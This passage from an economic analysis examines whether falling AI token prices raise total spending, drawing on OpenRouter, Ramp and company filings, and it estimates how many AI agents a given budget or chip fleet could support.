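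Even 0.7 is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that if expensive models have advantages missing from the data, the estimate is biased toward zero. The figure also conflicts with how companies set prices. A seller facing an elasticity of 0.7 could raise its price by 10 percent, lose about 6 percent of its volume, and earn more revenue from fewer tokens. A profit-maximizing company would keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive to it.

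Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, separate the effect of price from that of quality by comparing prices for the same model. On OpenRouter, more than 20 companies host some of the open-weight models. Their prices differ, and the differences change from day to day. When one host cuts its price, the researchers can compare the change in its use with that of other hosts of the same model. The release of a better model can't explain a difference between hosts, because it would affect them all.

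Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimates put the price elasticity of demand for a host's tokens just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a host that cut its price by 10 percent would sell about 12 percent more tokens and earn about 1 percent more revenue. The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower, because some of the extra tokens would otherwise have gone to another host. OpenRouter can make this switch automatically by routing requests according to price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely across the whole market.

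Their method has two weaknesses. Hosts don't change prices at random, and a host that cuts its price because business is slow will seem to get a poor response to the cut. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully remove this problem. The method also captures only quick reactions. No company rebuilds its product as a team of agents because one host is briefly cheaper, so the estimate provides almost no evidence for or against Zhang and Zhang's mechanism.

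### The GPT-5.6 discount

A much larger price change in the summer of 2026 resembled an experiment. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna at half price through OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14. It also cut its list prices on July 30, which brought the combined discount to 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price, so it can serve as a comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with daily use in the 19 days before it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its figures, as if the combined discount had applied for the whole period.

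| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price from July 30, compared with before | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Daily tokens | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Daily spending, roughly | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 | – |

Luna's price fell tenfold, and its use rose slightly more than tenfold. Terra's use rose less, but this increased revenue more.

These are elasticities for single products, which are nearly always higher than the elasticity of the whole market. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Competitors lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of the gain to share taken from competitors. The change in shares may overstate how many customers switched, because most competitors, though not Anthropic, still sold slightly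 more tokens than before. When a customer switches from an expensive Claude model to Luna, total spending falls even though spending on Luna rises.

Some of the new use may have come from outside the marketplace. If the half-price offer applied only on OpenRouter, anyone buying Luna directly from OpenAI could have halved their bill by switching to OpenRouter. OpenRouter would have recorded the switch as new demand, but total token use would not have risen.

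Use of Terra and Luna might also have grown without the discount, because the models were new. OpenRouter had started selling them and Sol on July 9, less than three weeks before the discount. Sol's flat use is evidence against a general surge, but a cheap model for bulk work may gain users at a different pace from an expensive one. Sol's use later jumped as soon as its own half-price offer began on August 17, which makes it more likely that price was a major cause in all three cases.

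Use after August 14 is harder to explain by price. When the offer ended, the price of Terra and Luna doubled, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the discount. Taken literally, the formula would give a negative elasticity. The average for the discount period includes its first days, when customers were only beginning to try the models, so it could hide a drop when the offer ended. Only 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the discounted models were still using them, so a small number of large customers must account for most of the later volume. A temporary discount can lead customers to test a model and build it into their products, so that their use keeps growing after the price goes back up.

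### Why raw totals mislead

The most impressive figures are OpenRouter's totals from early January to late November 2026, when paid tokens grew 52-fold, spending grew 8.4-fold, and the average price per token fell 84 percent. The formula gives an elasticity of about 2.2 for this period, well above the threshold for a Jevons paradox.

The 2.2 is correct only if the lower price caused all of the growth. To allow for other causes, one can add a factor *D*, the growth in use that would have happened at an unchanged price:

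> spending after ÷ spending before = r^(1−ε) × D

The totals alone can't determine both ε and *D*. All the rows below fit OpenRouter's figures equally well:

| Elasticity | Growth in use from cheaper tokens | Growth in use from other causes (D) | Effect of cheaper tokens on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 21-fold | falls by 60% |
| 1 | 6.2-fold | 8.4-fold | none |
| 1.5 | 15-fold | 3.4-fold | rises 2.5-fold |
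| 2.2 | 52-fold | none | rises 8.4-fold |

An 8.4-fold increase from other causes is plausible, because OpenRouter grew about that fast before prices fell. Aubakirova and Midha report that the marketplace once handled roughly 10 trillion tokens a year. Demirer and colleagues put its 2025 volume at more than 100 trillion, but report that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. If demand had grown tenfold again in 2026 for reasons unrelated to price, the elasticity would be 0.9, and cheaper tokens would have slightly reduced spending.

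Better models are probably the largest of these other causes. OpenRouter reports that only a few companies had models capable of long autonomous work in January and February. More followed during the year, including makers of open-weight models, and agents' share of spending rose from about a fifth in December 2025 to 54 percent in November. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about fifteen times the other's share of tokens, other things equal. This shows that customers respond strongly to quality, although it measures how they divide their use among models, not how much they use in total.

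New users also raised demand. OpenRouter served over 5 million developers in December 2025, according to Aubakirova and Midha, and more than 8 million users by about the middle of 2026, according to YipitData, a market research company. Some users probably switched from buying directly from AI companies, since Zhang and colleagues found that spending on OpenRouter grew faster than the revenue of the largest model developers. Lower prices may have attracted some of these people, but many would have come for better models or the convenience of having them all in one place.

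Using the average price per token is also a problem because the average falls when customers buy more cached input, as the coding agent's sessions showed. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the long session used 33 times as many tokens as the short one, at an average price 71 percent lower. If a customer switched from short sessions to long ones, the formula would give an elasticity of 2.8, even though OpenAI had not changed its prices. OpenRouter's totals show a similar pattern, probably in part because of longer agent sessions.

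### Why the quarterly figures fell from 5.5 to 1.2

OpenRouter also publishes its own measure of price elasticity. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth through November 16, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). At first glance, customers seem to have become far less sensitive to price within half a year.

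A more likely explanation is that prices barely moved in the spring. YipitData found that effective token prices across the services it tracks fell only 6 percent between January and the end of May. When the price hardly changes, the formula divides by a number close to zero. If use grows 40 percent for any reason while the price falls 6 percent, the result is 5.4. If the price instead falls 3 percent, the result is 11, and if it rises 3 percent, the result is about −11. The second-quarter figure may therefore reflect rapid growth from other causes while prices were fairly stable.

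Customers of the web-hosting company Vercel, which also sells access to many models, showed the same pattern. Vercel (2026) reports that their use and spending rose in June while the price per token stayed flat, so the formula gives no elasticity for that month. In July the price fell 13.6 percent and spending rose 37 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). That implies 59 percent more tokens and an apparent elasticity of 3.2. Demand had already grown in June without a price cut, so at least some of July's growth would probably have happened anyway.

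The fourth-quarter figure is more informative because prices fell substantially. In the latest four-week comparison that EconoTimes gives, paid tokens rose 39 percent and spending did not grow, which corresponds to an elasticity of one. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have begun to manage their AI costs more carefully. Large price cuts had come only in late September, so customers may also have needed more time to find new uses for cheaper tokens, in which case the longer-run response would be larger. If demand was still growing for other reasons, the true short-run elasticity was below one, because the 39 percent includes that growth.

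OpenRouter's measure leaves out direct purchases from AI companies, subscriptions, free models and requests made with customers' own keys. A customer who moves from a ChatGPT subscription to an agent on OpenRouter therefore adds to the measured growth, even if total spending on AI stays the same.

### Matching the price to the purchases

Some claims about the Jevons paradox compare a change in prices with a change in spending over a different period. Fortune (2026) reported in June that token prices had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023 and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". But Silicon Data's price index did not peak until late May, so prices were mostly not falling while spending doubled. The earlier price cuts may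 have had a delayed effect, but these figures can't establish that.

The choice of price index can change the result even more. Token volume on OpenRouter grew about 35-fold a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Zhang and colleagues calculate three price indexes for the same marketplace and almost the same period:

| Price index | Yearly change | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for quality | −71% | 2.9 |
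| Average price of the tokens bought | −17% | 19 |
| Same models from week to week, weighted by use | +11% | negative |

None of the three results is a usable elasticity, because new models and new users caused much of the growth. Dubach makes a similar comparison for Google, whose customers used 4.6 times as many tokens through its model services in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Comparing this growth with the MIT group's 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed result would give an elasticity between 0.7 and 0.95. But Dubach points out that this proves little, because Google's customers don't buy tokens at fixed-capability prices.

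### A better test, and what to assume until then

A marketplace or an AI company could settle much of this by giving a random half of its customers a lower price on all models for six months or more. Both groups would have access to the same new releases, so differences in their use would come from price. The researchers would need to measure each customer's total spending on AI, including purchases from other sellers, or they would again mistake switching for new demand. The lower price would also have to last long enough for customers to redesign their products, and a 19-day discount is too short for that.

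A company can estimate its own elasticity in a similar way from past data. After separating price cuts from changes in the mix, as described earlier, it can compare total AI spending on projects whose models became cheaper with total AI spending on projects whose models did not. The result will still be rough, because teams choose their models partly on price.

The existing evidence supports forecasting with an elasticity of about one in the months after a price cut. Values of 0.7 and 1.5 are reasonable alternatives, and the higher one allows for some redesign over a longer period. These values are judgments, not a statistical interval. If prices fall fivefold a year for two years, cheaper tokens would cut total spending by 62 percent at an elasticity of 0.7, leave it unchanged at 1, and raise it fivefold at 1.5. The forecast must then multiply that result by *D*, the growth from better models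 and new users. At an elasticity of one, spending changes only with *D*, so it can grow rapidly without any Jevons paradox.

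## What businesses and AI companies spent in 2025 and 2026

Payment records and company accounts show that American businesses' total spending on AI grew very fast until the summer of 2026 and then almost stopped growing, although they kept buying more tokens.

### The rise, and the budgets that ran out

Businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24 percent a month, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Other estimates are much lower. Ramp reported sixfold growth elsewhere, over a slightly longer period ending in April 2026, so the two calculations presumably use different samples or averages. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites analysts at the consulting firm Bain, who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew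 by 450 percent, which implies that spending rose 2.75-fold. A few very large customers can pull an average far above the growth of a typical business, so the 13-fold figure is a poor guide to how much any one company's bill grew.

Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months as employees adopted Claude Code. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the spending to more useful features for customers, and the company then capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Ramp also lists ServiceNow, a business-software company that reportedly spent its full-year budget early, and Microsoft, which reportedly began canceling Claude Code licenses. Among the biggest spenders on Ramp, AI costs jump by 50 percent or more in about one month out of four, so an annual budget would be hard to meet even if average spending were steady.

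Some employers had encouraged heavy use for its own sake, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Meta ranked employees by token use on internal leaderboards. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down its own leaderboard after employees ran throwaway tasks to climb the rankings. Duolingo considered AI use in performance reviews but later backed away from the idea. Such incentives raise demand for tokens without any change in price, and that demand disappears when the incentives end, so some of the growth in early 2026 was bound to be temporary.

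The most extreme story is probably the least reliable. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a consultant told Axios a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In Ramp's version of the story, the client had set no limits on employees' use. Half a billion dollars would be between an eighth and a third of Anthropic's average monthly revenue, which was about $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $3.9 billion in the second.

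Overruns on the scale of Uber's may also have been unusual. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) describe conversations with more than 50 business customers for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They concluded that the reports about Meta and Uber gave an exaggerated picture of other companies, because the events at those two stemmed from poor incentives that the firm did not find elsewhere. But they also found that token budgets had become normal by the end of June.

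### Two flat months and a small rise

In August and September, Ramp's customers spent about the same on tokens each month while using more of them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that this was the first time the company had seen this happen. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October to a new peak. Spending on tokens rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. Growth of 1.65 percent a month is about 22 percent a year, compared with 13-fold growth in the year to January.

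Token use was still growing quickly. The average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in the month before Kharazian's November update. If that fall applies to October's purchases, a 1 or 2 percent rise in spending means customers bought about 28 percent more tokens.

Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American companies. Technology, finance and professional services lead in adoption. Ramp's token data cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who switches to another seller looks like one who has cut back. This gap is growing, as the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3 percent in October. Ramp may also miss Claude or GPT purchases that a business makes through a cloud provider as part of a larger bill.

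Ramp's data for the most recent month are often incomplete. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1 percent of firms fell 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. News reports treated this as a sign of weakening demand. But Ramp had first estimated July spending at about $7,400, then raised the figure by about 8 percent when late transactions arrived. If August's figure later rose by the same proportion, the true decline was less than 3 percent. The same group spent $10,200 per employee in October, up 9 percent from September, which implies about $9,360 for September. That is 30 percent above the first estimate for August, so the August dip was either brief or partly due to missing data. Ramp warned that the estimate was volatile and could change, and that many engineers take vacations in August.

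Total spending was flat, but the split among departments changed. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though they were spending less than in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because companies were deploying chatbots. If the total had been the same in both months, the combined spending of all other departments would have fallen by about an eighth.

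### A few customers pay most of the bill

One percent of the businesses on Ramp account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp customers. The last column of the table shows what a company of 100 people would spend at each group's October rate.

| Businesses on Ramp | AI spending per employee per month | Monthly bill for 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $1,632 |
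| Top 10 percent | $801 | $80,100 |
| Top 1 percent | $10,200 | $1.02 million |

The median firm in the top 1 percent spends 625 times as much per employee as the median firm overall. Bain's analysts expect that tokens could one day account for 30 percent of a company's operating expenses and staff for 70 percent. A firm that spends $10,200 a month per employee is already past that ratio unless its average employee costs more than $23,800 a month. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, has said computing for his team costs far more than its people do.

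This concentration makes total spending fragile. If the top 1 percent cut their spending by 10 percent, everyone else would have to spend 40 percent more to make up for it. The firms in this group are also likely to cut back at the same time, because most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services that sell to similar customers and depend on similar investors.

Spending is so concentrated that neither the heaviest users nor the median firm represents the whole economy, so a forecast needs separate estimates for each group. If employers spent $10,200 a month on AI for each of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, the annual total would be close to $20 trillion, well over half of the country's economic output. At the median firm's $16.32, it would be about $31 billion, less than half of Anthropic's worldwide revenue at its third-quarter rate.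 Kharazian found little sign in October that the median firm was catching up. Its spending rose by 93 cents per employee, and spending in the top 10 percent was roughly flat.

### What the sellers reported

Anthropic's accounts at first seem to contradict Ramp's flat months. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, based on the company's securities filing, that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. A year earlier it was $1.4 billion. Growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but that is still very fast for three months.

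Most of this growth could have come from the spring, because a quarterly total can rise this much even if monthly revenue barely changes within the quarter. Growth of 144 percent a quarter is about 35 percent a month, and at that pace Anthropic would have earned around $5.1 billion in June. It then needed to average only $5.7 billion a month from July to September to reach $17 billion for the third quarter.

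The only monthly estimate available suggests that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in August and September, but slowly. Zhao (赵), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, reports the estimate, which the financial website ZeroHedge based on Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion at the end of July and an early quarterly total of $16.8 billion. It puts growth at 3.4 to 6.6 percent a month, down from about 33 percent a month in the first seven months of the year. The filing's slightly higher total raises the range to somewhere between 4 and 9 percent. Anthropic has customers outside Ramp's sample, so its sales could have grown modestly while spending by Ramp's customers stayed flat.

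According to the filing, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47, assuming customers had used the same number of tokens. This effect is small compared with the 22 percent fall in the effective price of Anthropic's tokens on Ramp, but the $600 million excludes savings from caching and cheaper models. Anthropic's September price cuts came in the last month of the quarter, so the fourth quarter will show more of their effect.

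Falling prices did not reduce Anthropic's costs. Its operating expenses rose 65 percent in the third quarter, to $17.5 billion, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Part of the increase was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The company attributed the increase mainly to computing capacity bought on short contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, or about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This includes training new models as well as running existing ones. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so it is counting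 on far higher sales than in 2026.

Google publishes token volumes but not what it earns from them. In the third quarter, developers and businesses sent nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its model services, or about 46 trillion a day, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That was up 40 percent in three months. Volume grew 4.6-fold over the full year, an average of 46 percent a quarter, so growth in the latest quarter was only slightly below that average.

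Revenue at Google's cloud division rose 103 percent over the same year, to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue divided by tokens fell by more than half, but this doesn't show that Google's price per token fell that much, because the division also sells storage, ordinary computing and office software. If customers paid an average of $1 per million tokens, a quarter at 32 billion tokens a minute would bring in about $4.2 billion, or 14 percent of the division's revenue. Other products would bring in the remaining 86 percent and could easily account for most of the revenue growth.

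Ramp Economics Lab found that the cached share of tokens used at Google is less than half that at its competitors, which suggests that fewer of Google's customers run agents. With a smaller cached share, the same number of tokens can represent more separate requests and, at equal list prices, a larger bill.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

Use of agents inside OpenAI kept accelerating through the summer. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. The estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at some date instead of assuming one rate for the whole period.

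The analysis appears to rest on figures OpenAI published a month earlier. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" means any member of the research organization, including managers and people who build its infrastructure, and the data cover most of their use. Together, their agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work.

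Willison describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily use from February to late August. Use was near zero in February, about $50 a day in April and about $150 in June. It stayed near that level into July, then quadrupled to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that employees had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the recent doubling rate may reflect a one-time jump to a better model rather than a lasting trend. That rate could not last long in any case, since twelve monthly doublings would take the median researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million a day.

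Growth may already have slowed by November, when *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. If that refers to the same 90th percentile as the $7,000 in August, use slightly more than tripled in three months, whereas monthly doubling would have multiplied it by eight.

OpenAI calculates this value by multiplying its researchers' tokens by the price an outside customer would pay, which includes a profit margin. Its actual expense is the chips, electricity and staff needed to produce the tokens. If OpenAI cut its list prices by a fifth, the reported value of the same work would fall by a fifth, even though the work would use as many chips as before. List prices are more useful for measuring what OpenAI gives up when chips are scarce, because chips that serve researchers' agents cannot serve paying customers or run other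 experiments. Even then, the list price is the right value only if OpenAI could have sold the same tokens at that price.

OpenAI's internal use is also weak evidence of how customers respond to prices. If researchers don't pay for tokens from their own budgets, a lower list price gives them no reason to use more. The growth must then come from better models, new tools, more available computing and changes in how people work. The factor *D* in the formula for total spending covers these influences, and OpenAI's data show that they can be very strong when money is not the limit.

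Some outside customers already spend comparable amounts. At $600 a day, a month of 21 working days comes to $12,600, close to the monthly $10,200 per employee at the median firm in Ramp's top 1 percent. These customers pay real money, so they have more reason to ask whether the work is worth it.

### Why spending stopped growing

Four explanations for the flat months make different predictions:

| Explanation | Token use after a price cut | Share of the strongest models | Later spending |
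|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have run out of uses | barely rises | little change | falls with prices |
| Cheaper models do the same work | rises only with new work | falls | grows again once customers have switched |
| Fixed budgets limit spending | rises just enough to use the budget | can rise, as the budget buys more | jumps when companies raise their budgets |
| New uses take time | rises slowly, then faster | depends on the use | grows, often in new departments |

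The first explanation fits worst, because token use rose by about 28 percent in October. Payment data don't count tasks, so they cannot rule out a narrower version, in which companies have run out of valuable tasks but their agents use more tokens on each one. Human attention could also limit use. At the end of November, Ramp Economics Lab found that people still direct and supervise most of the work behind AI spending, so use may depend on how many agents an employee can keep track of.

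Customers switched to cheaper models in August and September. Businesses told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to reduce use of the strongest models, whose share of tokens fell from 53 to 45 percent. This shift explains only a small part of the decline in effective prices over the same period. In September the strongest models accounted for 67.7 percent of spending, so their tokens cost on average about 2.6 times as much as those of other models. At that ratio, the drop in their share lowers the average price by only about 7 percent. In October the shift appears to have paused, as the strongest models' share of spending rose to 69.5 percent.

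Budget limits fit the October totals best. A company with a fixed budget buys 27 percent more tokens when the price falls by 21 percent, very close to the estimated increase of 28 percent. Other combinations could produce the same result, such as a weak response to price combined with some growth from better models. However, spending per employee at the median firm in the top 1 percent of spenders rose by 9 percent in October. If the whole group's spending had grown that much, total spending would have risen by about 7 percent. It rose by less than 2 percent, so some of the very largest customers probably held their spending down or cut it. Budget controls at the companies with the biggest bills could explain this, but so could changes in which firms make up the top 1 percent.

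The growth in customer support spending is the best evidence that new uses appear after a delay. It was almost nonexistent in June but made up more than an eighth of classified spending four months later. It may not restore the earlier growth in total spending. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on fast, cheap models and notes that their spending has not taken off as engineering's did early in the year.

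An earlier pause also turned out to be temporary. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* reported that the share of businesses paying for AI fell to 43.8 percent in September 2025, the second decline that year. By October 2026 it was 56.8 percent. The comparison is loose because that pause was in the number of customers rather than their spending, but it is a reason not to forecast from two or three months of data.

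The most likely explanation, based on evidence through November, is that large customers limited their budgets just as prices fell, while new uses were still too small to add much spending. Early 2027 should be a better test, because many companies will set new annual budgets then. Ramp has seen AI spending dip around November and December before, so weak figures for those two months would be poor evidence for any of the four explanations.

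## How to turn money and computing capacity into a number of AI workers

An estimate of how many agents could work at once can start from money or from chips. The budget method starts from the price of tokens:

> number of agents = yearly budget ÷ (price per token × tokens per agent-hour × hours per year)

The capacity method starts from what chips can process:

> number of agents = number of chips × tokens per chip-hour ÷ tokens per agent-hour

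Estimates from money and from computing capacity both depend on the number of tokens an agent uses in an hour, so an error in that number changes both results by the same factor. The two results can still differ, because the price of a token depends on profit margins, competition and the customer's choice of model as well as on the computing needed to produce it.

### From a budget to a number of agents

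OpenRouter's figures give a first estimate of tokens per agent-hour. Agentic requests on the marketplace average 86,200 tokens, and the median gap between them is 8.5 seconds. An agent working at that rate would use 36.5 million tokens an hour. At November's price of $0.12 per million tokens, it would cost $4.38 an hour, or about $38,000 a year running day and night. A million such agents would cost about $38 billion a year. At January's price of $1.00 per million tokens, one agent would cost $36.50 an hour.

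The same rate gives a rough count of the agents already at work. OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, and about 79 percent of them came from agentic keys. Either 32,000 agents running nonstop or about 135,000 agents running 40 hours a week would use that many agentic tokens.

The figure of 36.5 million tokens an hour is probably too high as an average, because it combines a mean request size with a median gap. A few long pauses can raise the mean gap far above the median. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes recorded coding-agent sessions from its authors' own firm, SemiAnalysis. The median pause between an agent's requests was 3.84 seconds, but about a tenth of the pauses lasted over a minute, and those long pauses alone add at least 6 seconds to the mean. If the mean gap on OpenRouter were 30 seconds, an agent would use 10.3 million tokens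 and cost $1.24 an hour, and the platform's traffic would equal that of 114,000 agents running nonstop.

OpenRouter also measures the gap for each API key, and one key can run several agents. If a typical key ran four, each agent would send a request only every 34 seconds. The implied output speed is also high. One percent of 86,200 tokens is about 860, and writing that many every 8.5 seconds means about 100 tokens per second, with no time left for running tools. By comparison, the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search averaged 41 tokens per second, and those that built Anthropic's compiler averaged 7. The figure of 36.5 million tokens per hour therefore applies to an agent that works without waiting.

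The price is just as uncertain, because $0.12 is an average dominated by cheap open-weight models. The table applies other prices to the same agent. The results for the two list prices are based on the assumption that output is 1 percent of tokens and 90 percent of the input is cached.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Per agent-hour | A million agents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's agentic customers, November | $0.12 | $4.38 | $38 billion |
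| GPT-6.1 Sol, list price | $0.39 | $14 | $124 billion |
| OpenRouter's agentic customers, January | $1.00 | $36.50 | $320 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2, list price | $1.37 | $50 | $438 billion |

A budget that pays for a million agents at OpenRouter's average price pays for about 88,000 on Fable 5.2. The larger fleet is worth having only if the cheaper models can do the work. Actual bills can be higher still. Quilici and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis staff used 610 billion tokens worth more than $3 million, or about $4.90 per million tokens. The staff may have paid the higher prices of earlier models, or lost their cached text during long breaks.

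An hour of an agent's running time also differs from an hour of human work. OpenRouter's average agentic conversation has 112 turns, which take about 16 minutes at the median gap between turns and cost roughly $1.16. If one such conversation finished a job that takes a person an hour, the equivalent of a human hour would cost $1.16, or $4.64 if the agent needed four attempts. An agent can also run for 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so an estimate of "a million AI workers" can be off by a factor of four even without counting uncertainty about how much the agents get done.

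### From chips to a number of agents

The capacity method requires choosing a chip, a model and an output speed for each agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is a good current example. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports how fast Nvidia's B300 chip runs this model when a test program replays recorded coding-agent sessions. At an output speed of 50 tokens per second for each user, one chip processes 71,955 tokens per second, counting cached input, fresh input and output together. That is 259 million tokens an hour, enough for about seven agents at 36.5 million each. A million agents would need about 141,000 chips.

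| Model | Output speed per user | Tokens per second per chip | Agents per chip | Chips for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 87,616 | 8.6 | 116,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 71,955 | 7.1 | 141,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 11,247 | 1.1 | 902,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 8,337 | 0.8 | 1.2 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 4,418 | 0.4 | 2.3 million |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 4,051 | 0.4 | 2.5 million |

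Faster agents need more chips because a chip can speed up each reply only by serving fewer requests at once. The sixfold drop between 50 and 75 tokens per second is probably not a fixed property of the chip, since the best results at those two speeds came from different serving programs. Better software could make the drop smaller. The rows for slower output also assume that each agent does more work than it could. At 50 tokens per second, writing 860 tokens takes 17 seconds, so an agent could not send a request every 8.5 seconds. Each chip would therefore serve more agents than the table shows, but each agent would do less work per hour.

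The last row, from Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, covers Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Quilici and colleagues think Claude Fable 5 is about that large. If they are right, running a fleet of agents on a frontier model takes about twice as many chips as running the same fleet at the same speed on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Most of the 71,955 tokens per second are cached input. In the SemiAnalysis runs with DeepSeek V4 models, the median request had about 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. If those proportions hold and 92 percent of the input is cached, the chip reuses about 66,000 tokens each second, processes 5,500 new input tokens and generates 340 output tokens. That is enough output for about seven agents writing at once, at 50 tokens per second each.

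Many more agents can have a session open, because most of them are waiting for a tool or for their turn on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test in which eight B300s handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip. Even at the highest throughput SemiAnalysis has measured for this model and chip, 97,619 tokens per second per chip, each of those sessions could use at most 7.3 million tokens an hour, a fifth of the rate in the budget method. A B300 can therefore support about 48 agents if waiting agents count as workers, or about seven if they don't.

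Memory limits the number of open sessions. The eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens of stored conversation in their fast memory, or 112,000 for each of the 384 sessions. Eight of the older B200 chips could keep 22 million, enough for 196 sessions of the same length. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but it has room for roughly twice as much conversation because the model's parameters take up the same space on both servers, about 800 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Agents with conversations twice as long would need twice the memory for them, even if they wrote no more.

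Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) presents a benchmark that counts agents directly rather than converting from tokens. The test adds simulated coding agents to a system until output is too slow or the wait for a reply is too long. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the test runs at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second and reports the number of agents per chip and per megawatt. Its average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, less than a third of the average on OpenRouter, so its counts would be too high for agents with longer conversations.

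### Why a token count does not determine the computing

The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of computing. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost of chat traffic with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens at $0.30 per million tokens. Comparisons in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* imply a cost of about $0.0075 per million tokens for coding agents with the same model, chip and output speed. The agents' tokens are about 40 times cheaper to process because most of them are cached.

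*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on small reasoning models, separates reading from writing when it estimates the cost of a run on a rented chip. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this formula:

> cost = hourly rent ÷ 3,600 × (tokens read ÷ reading speed + tokens written ÷ writing speed)

For an agent, "tokens read" should include only fresh input, with a smaller third term for loading cached text. Leaving out this distinction can make an estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a writing speed of 2,787 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, on a cluster of 96 H100s. An agent would occupy 3.6 chips if all 36.5 million tokens of an agent-hour had to be written at that speed. Only 1 percent of those tokens are output, so one chip can write enough for 27 agents. The true number is lower because the chip must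 also read.

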